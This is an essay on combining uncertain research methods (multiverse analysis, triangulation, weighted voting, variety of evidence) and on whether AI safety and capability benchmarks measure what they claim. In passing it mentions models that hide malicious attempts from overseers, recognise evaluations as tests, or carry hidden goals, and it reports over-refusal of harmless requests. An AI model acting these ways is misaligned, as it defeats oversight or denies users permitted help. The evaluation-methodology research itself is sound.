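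Better models will probably label sentences more accurately, but they are less likely to remove disagreements like the one over trading volume, where the question can be read in more than one way and more skill does not reveal which meaning was intended. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with one standard statistic, while 87% of those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose another. A researcher who used only one of these models would have seen much less disagreement but would have had no more reason to trust the answer.

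### Three published findings in the multiverse

Linde and colleagues ran multiverse analyses of three published studies. The first had found that news outlets cover China more if their country trades more with it. Linde and colleagues varied six choices, including the list of keywords and the statistical model, which gave 144 combinations. Every estimate was positive, although some were too uncertain to rule out zero. Some combinations gave no result because the software never finished.

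The second study concerned friendships in primary-school classrooms. Its finding that helpful children have more friendships held in all but 5 of 324 combinations, but its finding that children befriend others who are about as helpful as themselves held in only 47. The latter result depended heavily on how the researchers measured similarity. It held in 41 of the 162 combinations that used the absolute difference between two children's scores, as the original study did, but in only 6 of the 162 that used the squared difference.

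The third study bears directly on the state-of-the-art fallacy. It compared several ways of detecting "communion", roughly warmth and concern for others, in the words of German politicians. It then used the language model DeepSeek-V3, chosen for having the highest F1 score, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties showed more communion. Linde and colleagues repeated the analysis with other language models and older methods, in 960 combinations. Most of the estimates pointed the same way, and they judge that a support vector machine, a much older classifier that needs much less computing power, would probably have led to the same conclusion. One language model failed to give a usable label for more than half the texts. Such failures were more common for some parties than for others, which could distort the comparison.

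Linde and colleagues did not rerun DeepSeek-V3, because they consider company-hosted models impossible to reproduce, so their multiverse tests the conclusion without the tool that produced it. They kept the lower-scoring tools in the analysis because a modest lead in F1 does not show that a tool's mistakes are spread evenly across parties. If one tool were clearly better, adding worse ones would only add noise. The results on LLM hacking support keeping tools that are slightly less accurate, but not very poor ones, since Baumann and colleagues found that the risk of LLM hacking typically exceeded 40% when F1 fell below 0.5.

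### More methods, more chances to pick a welcome answer

Checking a conclusion in many ways makes it easier to report only the favorable results. If researchers run twenty independent tests of a false claim, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data are related, so the chance is usually lower, but researchers can also try far more than twenty.

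Baumann and colleagues had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt for each task. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

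AI agents make this kind of selective reporting easy. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran almost 5,000 automated analyses of three datasets. One dataset concerned whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. When 29 human teams had analysed it earlier, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected more than half of the analyses by agents looking for support, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

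The usual answer is to fix the set of analyses before seeing any results, and then report all of them. A researcher who runs twenty analyses and gets one welcome answer must then publish the other nineteen too. Baumann and colleagues recommend this for models and prompts. Linde and colleagues add that choosing the set can itself introduce bias, so independent experts should review the list first.

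Reviewers would need to watch for padding with inferior or redundant analyses. Linde and colleagues describe a multiverse of 3.6 billion combinations. A critic argued that it mixed good analyses with so many inferior ones that the findings looked weaker than they were. An analyst can also make a finding look stronger by adding thousands of nearly identical analyses that are bound to agree. A list of analytic choices can also leave out something important. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 analytic choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents fell outside a fixed list of categories, and that one such choice changed a conclusion.

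A field could also prevent selective reporting by requiring every study to use the same method with the same settings. But any bias in that method would then affect every study, and nobody would run an analysis that could expose it.

### Methods that may not address the same claim

A different objection is that methods can rest on such different assumptions that their results neither support nor contradict each other. Ahmed and Sil, in *When Multi-Method Research Subverts Methodological Pluralism*, argue that combining methods reduces error only if the methods rest on similar assumptions about what exists and what causation is. For example, a researcher might use statistics to propose a general law about immigration and welfare across countries, while an ethnographer describes what "deserving" help means to the residents of one town. The ethnographer's account could be accurate without making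 the law any more or less likely to be true.

The political scientist Pepinsky found a similar difficulty even among researchers who agree about objective knowledge. Many statistical studies estimate the average effect of a cause, while a case study tries to find out what caused a particular outcome. On a strict reading, therefore, no case study could confirm or refute a statistical result.

Ahmed and Sil want to preserve pluralism across a field rather than defend a single best method. They fear that pressure on every scholar to combine methods will drive out specialists, particularly those whose work fits poorly with statistics. But they accept that some combinations work. A large statistical comparison and a small set of case studies can check each other if both examine the same variables under the same conditions, and historical research can improve the coding of a statistical variable.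 Their argument therefore counts against requiring triangulation universally, and much less against pluralism.

In *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization*, Liron and Nissan-Rozen (2024) defend triangulation even between theories that lack a common framework. They imagine an economist who assumes that people choose rationally and a sociologist who explains institutions by their function in society. Neither theory assigns a probability to the other's findings, but both assign one to the same hypothesis, H. They also assume "rigidity", meaning that learning how strongly one method supports H should not change how reliable a person takes the other method to be, given H. They prove that if all the methods are reliable, confidence in H should rise with the number of methods that support it, regardless of the order of the results.

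Suppose someone thinks the conclusion is 50% likely to be true, and the economist's study raises this to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The sociologist's study alone would have raised 50% to 60%, multiplying the odds by 1.5. If it is equally strong evidence after the economist's result, the two studies together raise the odds to 10.5 to 3, or about 78%.

The assumption can fail. Liron and Nissan-Rozen themselves give an example with two fair dice, where the hypothesis that one shows a 5 and the other a 6 has a 1 in 18 chance of being true. Learning that the first die shows a 5 raises the chance to 1 in 6, as does learning the same about the second die. Learning both lowers it to zero. They use the example to show that pieces of evidence are not automatically independent. It also shows why favourable results should not simply be added up.

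Their reply also works only if both methods address the same hypothesis. The economist and the sociologist meet this condition if both predict that immigration will reduce support for welfare, but the ethnographer does not, because the ethnographic account of "deserving" includes no such prediction. Before combining methods, researchers need to state the claim precisely enough to see whether each method could produce evidence against it.

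### Why 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance of being right

The share of analyses that support a conclusion depends partly on which analyses the analyst chose to include, so it is not the probability that the conclusion is true. In one of ten published papers that Gao and Xiao reanalysed, the conclusion held in 58% of analyses with the paper's own definition of the outcome and in 2% with an alternative. If an analyst ran 50 analyses with each definition, 30 of the 100 would support the conclusion. If the analyst instead ran each analysis with the paper's own definition three times, removing outliers in a slightly different way each time, about 88 of 200 would support it, and the share would rise from 30% to 44% without any new evidence.

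Analyses that nobody thinks of don't affect the share. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line to the market data. None calculated relative changes, although 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had done so. The agents' instructions may have encouraged their choice.

Analyses of the same dataset also share its faults. In another of the ten papers, 91 of 192 analyses supported the published conclusion. Gao and Xiao then applied a placebo test, which checks whether the effect appears before it could have happened. Only 1 of the 91 passed. The other 90 found an "effect" at that earlier time, so their agreement probably came from a shared flaw.

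Analysts can also agree because they copy each other. When Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other agents, their estimates remained about as spread out as before. When they saw the five top-rated reports, many switched to those reports' methods. Among agents that converged on the same type of measure, the spread shrank by 80 to 99%. Some of the switching looked arbitrary, since most agents that had measured volume in dollars changed to shares, and most that had measured it in shares changed to dollars.

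Turning agreement into a probability requires a likelihood ratio and a starting probability, as it did for clean results. Suppose that 10% of the claims in some field are true, and that analyses reach 80% agreement on 60% of the true claims and, because of shared flaws in the data, on 20% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 60 true ones and 180 false ones would reach 80% agreement, so a claim with that much agreement would have a 25% chance of being true.

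## When several uncertain methods beat one, and when the best one wins

In the 1890s the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois surveyed nearly every household in Philadelphia's Seventh Ward, a mostly Black district, and tried to determine each one's income. No written accounts were available, so he relied on four estimates, based on the family's own answer, the average pay for its members' occupations, the working time they had lost, and the family's apparent circumstances, such as the state of the home, the rent and the presence of lodgers. He had doubts about all four. In *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), he placed each household in an income bracket using three or more of these estimates, usually giving the most weight to the family's own answer.

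Du Bois hoped that the methods would correct each other's errors but did not explain why they should. If all four are unreliable, their majority verdict could easily be unreliable too. In 2019, the philosophers Heesen, Bright and Zucker offered an explanation based on a model from voting theory. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin calls their approach Du Boisian methodological triangulation and accepts much of it, but objects to how it handles ties.

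### Methods that vote

In the model, a question has several possible answers, only one of which is correct, and each method votes for one answer. A triangulator accepts the answer with the most votes and breaks ties at random. A purist picks one method and always accepts its answer. The methods err independently of one another.

Heesen, Bright and Zucker state three theorems:

1. If all the methods are equally good, and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the triangulator is at least as likely to be right as the purist. With three or more methods the triangulator is strictly more likely to be right, and that chance approaches 1 as the number of methods grows.
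2. If one method is always right and the others guess, the triangulator is at least as likely to be right as a purist who picks a method at random. With two or more guessing methods, the triangulator is strictly more likely to be right.
3. The second theorem still holds if the one good method is merely better than guessing.

For the first theorem, imagine four income brackets and three methods. Each method chooses the correct bracket with probability 1/3 and each of the wrong ones with probability 2/9. A purist is right 27 times in 81, and the triangulator 29 times in 81. The triangulator's confidence should depend on how the vote splits:

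| Vote | How often it happens | How often the triangulator is then right |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods agree | 7% | 53% |
| Two agree | 57% | 39% |
| All three differ | 36% | 27% |

In an example of the second theorem, the family's own answer is always correct and the other two methods guess. At least one guess hits the correct bracket 7 times in 16, so the correct answer wins a majority. The guesses land on two different wrong brackets 6 times in 16, and a random choice among the three tied answers is right in a third of those cases. The triangulator is right 9 times in 16 overall. A purist who picks a method at random is right 8 times in 16, since 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

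Two methods that only guess can still help, because agreement is evidence of which method is the perfect one. When exactly two of the three methods agree, the perfect method is one of them two times out of three, since any pair is equally likely to match. A purist who picks one method blindly finds the perfect one only one time in three, and otherwise is right only if the chosen method guesses correctly.

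The third theorem covers a more realistic case, in which the family's answer is correct only a third of the time and the other two methods still give random answers. The triangulator is right 41 times in 144 and the random purist 40 times. Someone who knew which method was good would be right 48 times.

The second and third theorems therefore apply to people who do not know which method is best. Voting reduces accuracy for anyone who does know. In both examples, voting recovers only an eighth of the accuracy lost by not knowing which method is good, so identifying that method improves accuracy far more than voting does.

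Heesen, Bright and Zucker defend the comparison with a random purist by pointing out that social scientists often use the methods of the school that trained them, and that they chose the school before they could judge its merits. This defence is less convincing for AI evaluators who choose the top-ranked method, because even an imperfect ranking carries some information. A blind pick has a 33% chance of finding the good method, and in both examples a purist needs only a 42% chance to match the triangulator. However, the triangulator can also use the ranking, by letting the favoured method break ties. Relying on the favoured method alone is then better only if it has more than a 50% chance of being the good one. This is a reason to give the family's answer extra weight, as Du Bois did.

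The triangulator also depends on other people to run the methods. Heesen, Bright and Zucker do not claim that science would be better off if every scientist were a triangulator. A field could have many specialists who each stick to one method and a few readers who compare their results.

### What to do about a tie

Trpin objects that part of the triangulator's advantage comes from gambling on ties. Suppose that a researcher is classifying a group's health as good, average or poor, with one perfect method and two that guess. Trpin proposes that the triangulator should give no answer when there is a tie:

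| Approach | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one method at random | 15/27 | 12/27 | 0 |
| Vote and break ties at random | 17/27 | 10/27 | 0 |
| Vote and give no answer in a tie | 15/27 | 6/27 | 6/27 |

If voting gives no answer when there is a tie, it is right no more often than a random pick, but it is wrong half as often. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and giving no answer 0, a random pick scores 3/27, voting with guesses on ties 7/27 and voting without them 9/27. Trpin proves that withholding judgement is at least as good as guessing whenever giving no answer is worth at least the average of a right and a wrong answer. This is because a random choice between two or more tied answers is right at most half the time. In the health example it is right only a third of the time, so withholding would be better as long as giving no answer were worth more than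 −1/3.

The objection also affects the example for the first theorem. The triangulator is right 29 times in 81, but 8 of those are lucky guesses in three-way ties. Without them, the triangulator is right 21 times, fewer than the purist's 27. But a triangulator who withholds judgement in a tie is right 41% of the time when they do answer, compared with 33% for the purist.

Ties matter less for a question with two answers, such as whether a model is dangerous, because an odd number of methods cannot tie. Voting can then beat choosing a method at random without any guessing to break ties. If one method is perfect and two flip a coin, the majority is right three-quarters of the time, while a randomly chosen method is right two-thirds of the time.

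Withholding judgement has drawbacks. Trpin gives the example of a doctor in intensive care who may not have time for another round of tests. In research, the cases on which methods disagree may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the findings. A person with a low-status job and a rich spouse can look poor on one measure of economic status and well off on another. A study that discards everyone with conflicting measurements will lose many such people, and its conclusions may not apply to them.

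Trpin cites another critic of triangulation, the philosopher Stegenga, who rejects the idea that different methods often agree: "this is an empirical claim which is false". Stegenga calls such disagreement discordance. Frequent discordance would make triangulation almost useless if it only worked when methods agreed, but the voting model also covers disagreement and gives a reason to expect it. In the income example, all three methods were better than guessing, yet they disagreed 93% of the time. Discordance alone therefore does not show that the methods are worthless, but it does mean that a triangulator will usually have to act on a split vote, which deserves much less confidence than a unanimous one.

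### When an evaluator knows how accurate each method is

The case for relying on one method becomes stronger when people know how accurate the methods are. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a question with two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and voters who err independently. If a voter is right with probability p, the rule most likely to give the correct answer is a vote in which that voter has the weight

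w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Nitzan and Paroush, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), had reached the same rule. It follows from multiplying odds. A method with an accuracy of 0.9 is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so an answer of "dangerous" multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 9, and an answer of "safe" divides them by 9. Each independent method changes the odds in this way, and taking logarithms lets us add weights instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, 0.7 has 0.85, 0.6 has 0.41 and a coin flip has 0.

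If the methods have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker ones have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the best method's 2.20, so the best method's answer should be used even when the other two agree against it. An equal vote would be right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best method alone. That is still much better than picking a method at random, which would be right 76.7% of the time.

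Adding another method of accuracy 0.7 brings the combined weight of the three weaker methods to 2.54. The best rule is then to follow the 0.9 method unless all three others contradict it, which raises accuracy to 91%. An equal vote of the four, with ties broken at random, would be right only 84.7% of the time.

| Accuracy of the methods | Random pick | Equal vote | Best method alone | Weighted vote |
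|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.767 | 0.868 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.720 | 0.877 | 0.900 | 0.927 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.673 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.719 | 0.700 | 0.719 |

The last three rows use Shapley and Grofman's examples. In the row with five methods, the weaker three matter only when the two best disagree. In the last two rows, improving the weakest method from 0.55 to 0.65 changes the best rule from following one method to giving all three an equal vote. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) gives the general condition for three voters: an equal vote beats the best voter if any two weights add up to more than the third. It also shows that if every member of an odd-numbered group has an accuracy of 0.7, adding two members with accuracies of 0.65 and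 0.6 makes the majority more accurate, however large the group is.

A properly weighted vote can never be worse than the best method alone, because it could give that method all the weight. This is a good argument for using several methods, but it depends on knowing how accurate each method is. The gains in the table are also small, from 0 to 2.7 percentage points. If running three more methods is expensive, an evaluator could reasonably decide against it for one extra percentage point, unless the mistakes it prevents are very serious. The rule also assumes that a method is equally accurate on dangerous and safe models. A method that rarely raises false alarms but misses many dangerous models would need one weight for its "dangerous" verdicts and another for its "safe" verdicts.

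The methods' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If the three methods with 0.7 accuracy always made the same mistakes, they would amount to one method with a weight of 0.85, and the method with 0.9 accuracy should decide. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are related into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as a single voter.

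Related errors can also make a majority more accurate. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If each of the others is right 90% of the time, the three have an average accuracy of 60%. Three independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 65% of the time, but these three do so 81% of the time, because their mistakes tend not to coincide. A unanimous vote, however, is always wrong, because it includes the voter who is certain to be wrong. The example is artificial, but it shows that counting how many methods agree is not enough to determine how much to trust them.

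### Hudson's case against agreement

The philosopher Robert Hudson argues in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (2026) that there is no advantage in using several procedures to establish the same claim, since it makes little sense to add a less reliable procedure to a reliable one. Under the weighted rule, this is true in some cases but not in general. Two methods with an accuracy of 0.7 can never improve on a verdict from a 0.9 method, but three can.

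Hudson also argues that the usual mathematics makes support too easy to obtain. The mathematics requires each procedure to be better than chance and independent of the others, given whether the claim is true. Hudson thinks a trivially modified experiment, or even the same experiment repeated later, would meet these conditions. A scientist could then become almost certain of a claim by repeating one mediocre experiment, which is absurd.

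The conclusion is absurd, but the mistake is treating the repetitions as independent. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high today will probably do so again tomorrow, so a second weighing is not independent of the first even if the person's true weight is fixed. Hudson recognises that procedures can share causes of error, but doubts that defenders of convergence can deal with them. To show why, Hudson adapts an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which several witnesses report the same licence number for a cab. It seems very unlikely that they would all make up the same number, but if the driver has a trick plate showing a false one, they can all have good eyesight, report independently and still be wrong.

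This example shows a limit of voting. The witnesses' agreement is strong evidence of what the plate displayed but weak evidence of the cab's registration. More witnesses would not help, but checking the engine's serial number might. AI evaluations can have the same problem, for instance if a model recognises all of them as tests.

Hudson recommends what he calls coherence arguments, which use different procedures to establish different properties. If one test shows that an object tastes sweet, another that it is white inside and another that it is crunchy, it is probably an apple. In the sixteenth century, people could believe that the Sun goes round the Earth because the Church taught it, because they found Copernicus unconvincing or because they had read Ptolemy. Asking more people why they agreed would not have exposed the mistake. Galileo did more to expose it by observing the phases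 of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which fitted poorly with the rest of the Earth-centred account.

This is good advice, but it is closer to triangulation than Hudson suggests. Sweetness, whiteness and crunchiness are all evidence that the object is an apple, and someone deciding whether to eat it needs to combine them. Similarly, an evaluator could test whether a model can write malicious code, whether it tries to do so unprompted, and whether it hides the attempt from its overseers. These are different properties, but the developer still has to make one decision about whether to release the model.

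### Repeating a test or using a different one

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) shows that two positive results from different instruments are not always more convincing than two from the same instrument. This is an exception to the variety-of-evidence thesis, which many scientists and philosophers accept. The thesis holds that diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal.

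In their model, an instrument has a probability r of being perfectly reliable. Otherwise it ignores the facts and gives a positive report at random, with probability a. If the evaluator receives two positive reports about the same testable claim, repeating the test on one instrument gives more support than using two independent instruments when

(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2.

Suppose the claim initially has a 50% chance of being true, the instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time. One positive report raises the claim's probability to 69%. A second positive report raises it to 84% if it comes from another such instrument, but to 88% if it comes from the same one. An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports in a row, so the second report makes it more likely that the instrument is reliable, which makes both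 reports more credible.

The exception can occur only if the instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable, and if an unreliable one gives positive reports less than half the time. If each instrument has a 70% chance of being reliable, two instruments do better than one used twice, raising the probability to 99.4% rather than 98.3%.

The result also depends on unreliable instruments behaving like dice. Many faulty instruments make the same mistake every time, as a miscalibrated scale does. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones and found that this rescued the thesis in the comparison between fully shared and fully independent sources. If an unreliable instrument in the example has a 20% chance of being stuck on "positive" and an 80% chance of being stuck on "negative", the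 results are:

| How an unreliable instrument behaves | After one positive report | After two from the same instrument | After two from different instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 69% | 88% | 84% |
| Always gives the same answer | 69% | 69% | 84% |

Repeating a test helps with random error but not with a fixed bias, and an AI evaluator could face either. Running a benchmark again helps to show whether a low score was due to randomness in the model's answers. It does not help if the questions were in the training data, because the score will be inflated every time.

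Most real instruments are somewhere in between. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, give the example of medical research, where sponsored studies are biased toward reporting that a drug works but can still report that it does not. Their model allows for this, and for chance errors by unbiased instruments. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, they report that the thesis still has exceptions, but far fewer than in the earlier models, and that it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

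Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, distinguish two ways to vary evidence. One is to use instruments that fail for different reasons, and the other is to test different consequences of the hypothesis. In their model with systematic bias, two instruments with independent reliability always give more support than two whose reliability is fully shared. Testing different consequences, however, can give less support than testing one consequence twice.

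For example, an auditor might suspect that a model has a hidden goal. Signs of the goal would appear in 30% of the model's emails and 30% of its code if it had the goal, and in 10% of each if it didn't. The auditing tool has only a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tool has an 80% chance of reporting the goal everywhere. If the auditor initially puts the probability of a hidden goal at 50%, two positive reports about the same email raise it to 52%, while one about an email and one about a piece of code raise it to only 51%. Even a model with the hidden goal would rarely reveal it in both the email and the code, so positive reports about both suggest the tool is unreliable.

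The difference is tiny in this example because the tool is so poor. But Claveau and Grenier found exceptions even with sources that are probably reliable, and conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For an evaluator adding a second method, their results favour one that would fail for different reasons over one that merely tests a different behaviour.

### What an evaluator must know before relying on one method

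An evaluator who wants to rely on one method needs to know more than that it came first in a ranking. It must be accurate enough to outweigh all the other available methods together. For independent methods and a question with two equally likely answers, this means that its odds of being right must be greater than the product of the others' odds. If the other methods each have an accuracy of 0.7, the best one should decide alone only if its accuracy is above the following level:

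| Number of other methods | Accuracy the best method needs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 92.7% |
| 5 | 98.6% |
| 5, all making the same mistakes | 70% |

The last row shows why the evaluator also needs to know how much the methods' errors overlap. The evaluator should trust a method with an accuracy of 0.9 over five others that share all their mistakes, but not over five independent ones that all disagree with it. Accuracy scores alone don't show the overlap, so the evaluator has to look at which cases each method gets wrong.

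Measuring a method's accuracy requires a fairly large number of test cases for which the evaluator already knows the right answer. Suppose a method gets 45 out of 50 such cases right. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. That range includes 84.5%, the accuracy it needs to overrule two methods that are each 70% accurate, so the evaluator can't be confident that it should decide alone. With 180 right out of 200, the interval would run from about 85% to 93%, which is barely enough. The calculation also treats the other methods' accuracy as known, but it would be uncertain too.

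These cases must also resemble the model the evaluator wants to judge, and AuditBench's models may not, because their behaviours were planted. AuditBench's ranking is a good reason to give the best tool more weight, or to use it to break a tie. Before using that tool to overrule all the others, an evaluator would also need to know its false-alarm rate, which AuditBench cannot provide, and how well it works on models whose behaviours nobody planted.

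## Whether evaluations with the same label measure the same thing

Counting votes or multiplying odds makes sense only if the methods measure the same thing. Two benchmarks can both be labeled "bias" even though one measures whether a model relies on stereotypes and the other mostly measures how carefully it reads. Agreement between them is then no extra evidence of prejudice, and they can disagree without either being wrong. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for it.

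### The matrix of traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and correlating every set of scores with every other. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). The invented figures below are for an evaluator who tests 50 models for honesty and for refusal of harmful requests, measuring each trait with both a multiple-choice quiz and a conversation.

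| | Refusal, quiz | Honesty, quiz | Refusal, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, quiz | 0.30 | | |
| Refusal, conversation | **0.65** | 0.15 | |
| Honesty, conversation | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.25 |

The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait, and they are the highest in the table, as they should be. The 0.30 and 0.25 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They are slightly higher than the 0.15 and 0.10, where both trait and method differ, so the method has some influence on the scores. If the bold figures were 0.20 and the two quizzes had a correlation of 0.70, a model's score on the refusal quiz would predict its score on the honesty quiz far better than it predicted refusals in conversation. The evaluator should then suspect that the quizzes mainly measure skill at taking quizzes.

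Researchers who compare AI benchmarks usually correlate rankings, with Spearman's formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. If a second benchmark swaps the top two of five models and also the bottom two, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

A high correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading if something else drives both scores. Suppose each benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and they otherwise have nothing in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which could be mistaken for evidence that they measure the same concept. An evaluator would detect this only by comparing them with benchmarks for other concepts and finding a correlation of 0.64 there too.

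### Agreement within and between concepts

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and the other 39 aspects of safety such as refusal and bias. The models had between half a billion and 685 billion parameters, and ranged in age from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires concept and method to vary systematically, but benchmark designers do not vary them this way. The team therefore gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, and compared correlations between benchmarks with the same label to correlations between benchmarks with different labels.

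The team first dropped eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning that the best model was hardly ahead of the median one. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The other four benchmarks the team dropped mostly measured whether models followed formatting instructions. One of them, bAbI, required a single-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north" for the route from an office to a garden. Models that followed the instruction got these questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

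On the remaining 48 benchmarks, model rankings agreed consistently within each capability concept, but the average correlation within safety concepts was 0.29 lower. Two benchmarks for refusal, for bias or for safety detection (recognising unsafe content) often had a correlation near zero or below it. A model could therefore be among the least biased on one bias benchmark and among the most biased on another. The gap between capability and safety correlations was 0.38 among models released from October 2024 onward and 0.21 among older ones, so the result does not depend on weak, outdated models.

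Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Apart from summarization, benchmarks for different capabilities agreed with each other as well as benchmarks for the same capability did. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with individual answers, using a simple version of the exam formula. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether estimating one ability per model or a separate ability for each benchmark better predicted held-out answers. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the second increase should have been clearly larger. An evaluator who treats reasoning and knowledge scores as independent evidence is probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

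Refusal and over-refusal were much easier to tell apart. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Treating the two as separate abilities raised AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts, and the rankings had an average correlation of −0.42. Models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to refuse too many harmless ones, which is the problem over-refusal benchmarks were designed to detect.

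Desai and colleagues warn against treating weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction, because a safety concept may have many dimensions. They give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not go together. Similarly, a model might refuse every blunt request for malware but comply when the request is part of a story. Two refusal benchmarks that each covered one of these situations would rank the model very differently, and both could be accurate, though neither would measure refusal in general. An evaluator should report both scores, since averaging them would hide the weakness.

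Agreement between rankings is also of limited use for a decision about one model. Suppose that two benchmarks put 53 models in the same order, but 50 models pass the first and only 3 pass the second. The rank correlation is 1, yet 47 models pass one benchmark and fail the other. And when the models vary widely in size, much of the agreement may come from differences that are obvious without a benchmark, whereas developers usually have to judge a model that is close to its strongest competitors.

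### Shared formats

Campbell and Fiske's matrix can also show whether a shared method creates agreement. Desai and colleagues applied it to benchmarks for race and gender bias. If these measure what their names suggest, two gender-bias tests from different benchmarks should agree better than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between tests from the same benchmark. Models with strong gender stereotypes may well have strong racial ones too, but that would not explain why two measures of gender bias agree so poorly.

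They then examined the score format for benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Using a regression, they estimated how far a shared format and a shared concept each predicted agreement between two benchmarks:

| How the regression divided formats | Effect of shared format | Effect of shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact matching, free response with a language-model judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
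| Language-model judge or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

In the three-way comparison, format was twice as good a predictor as concept. In the two-way comparison, scoring by a language model was the main predictor, and concept had no positive effect. The result hardly changed when Desai and colleagues replaced their default judge with another model. Judges are a plausible cause of shared error, since one judge's quirks can affect every benchmark it scores.

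However, the two-way comparison is weaker evidence than its large coefficient suggests. Language models scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension ones, so the scoring method overlapped almost completely with the topic in this sample. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models similarly, and because neither kind uses language-model judges, the regression can attribute their agreement to format. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did resemble other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled other refusal tests, but a single benchmark is limited evidence. The comparison of race and gender bias avoids this problem and is better evidence for the influence of design.

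### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that assumes men are stronger would choose John, but a model that reasons badly might too. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 in absolute correlation (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

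The fairness test in DecodingTrust, another benchmark, behaves similarly. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes that include race, gender and education, and they score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may therefore look less fair. This test was more closely associated with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.14.

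These problems matter in practice because developers rely on such scores. BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5, and the only one Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model could score higher because it reads ambiguous passages better, yet be just as likely to stereotype people when it writes a job reference or a short story.

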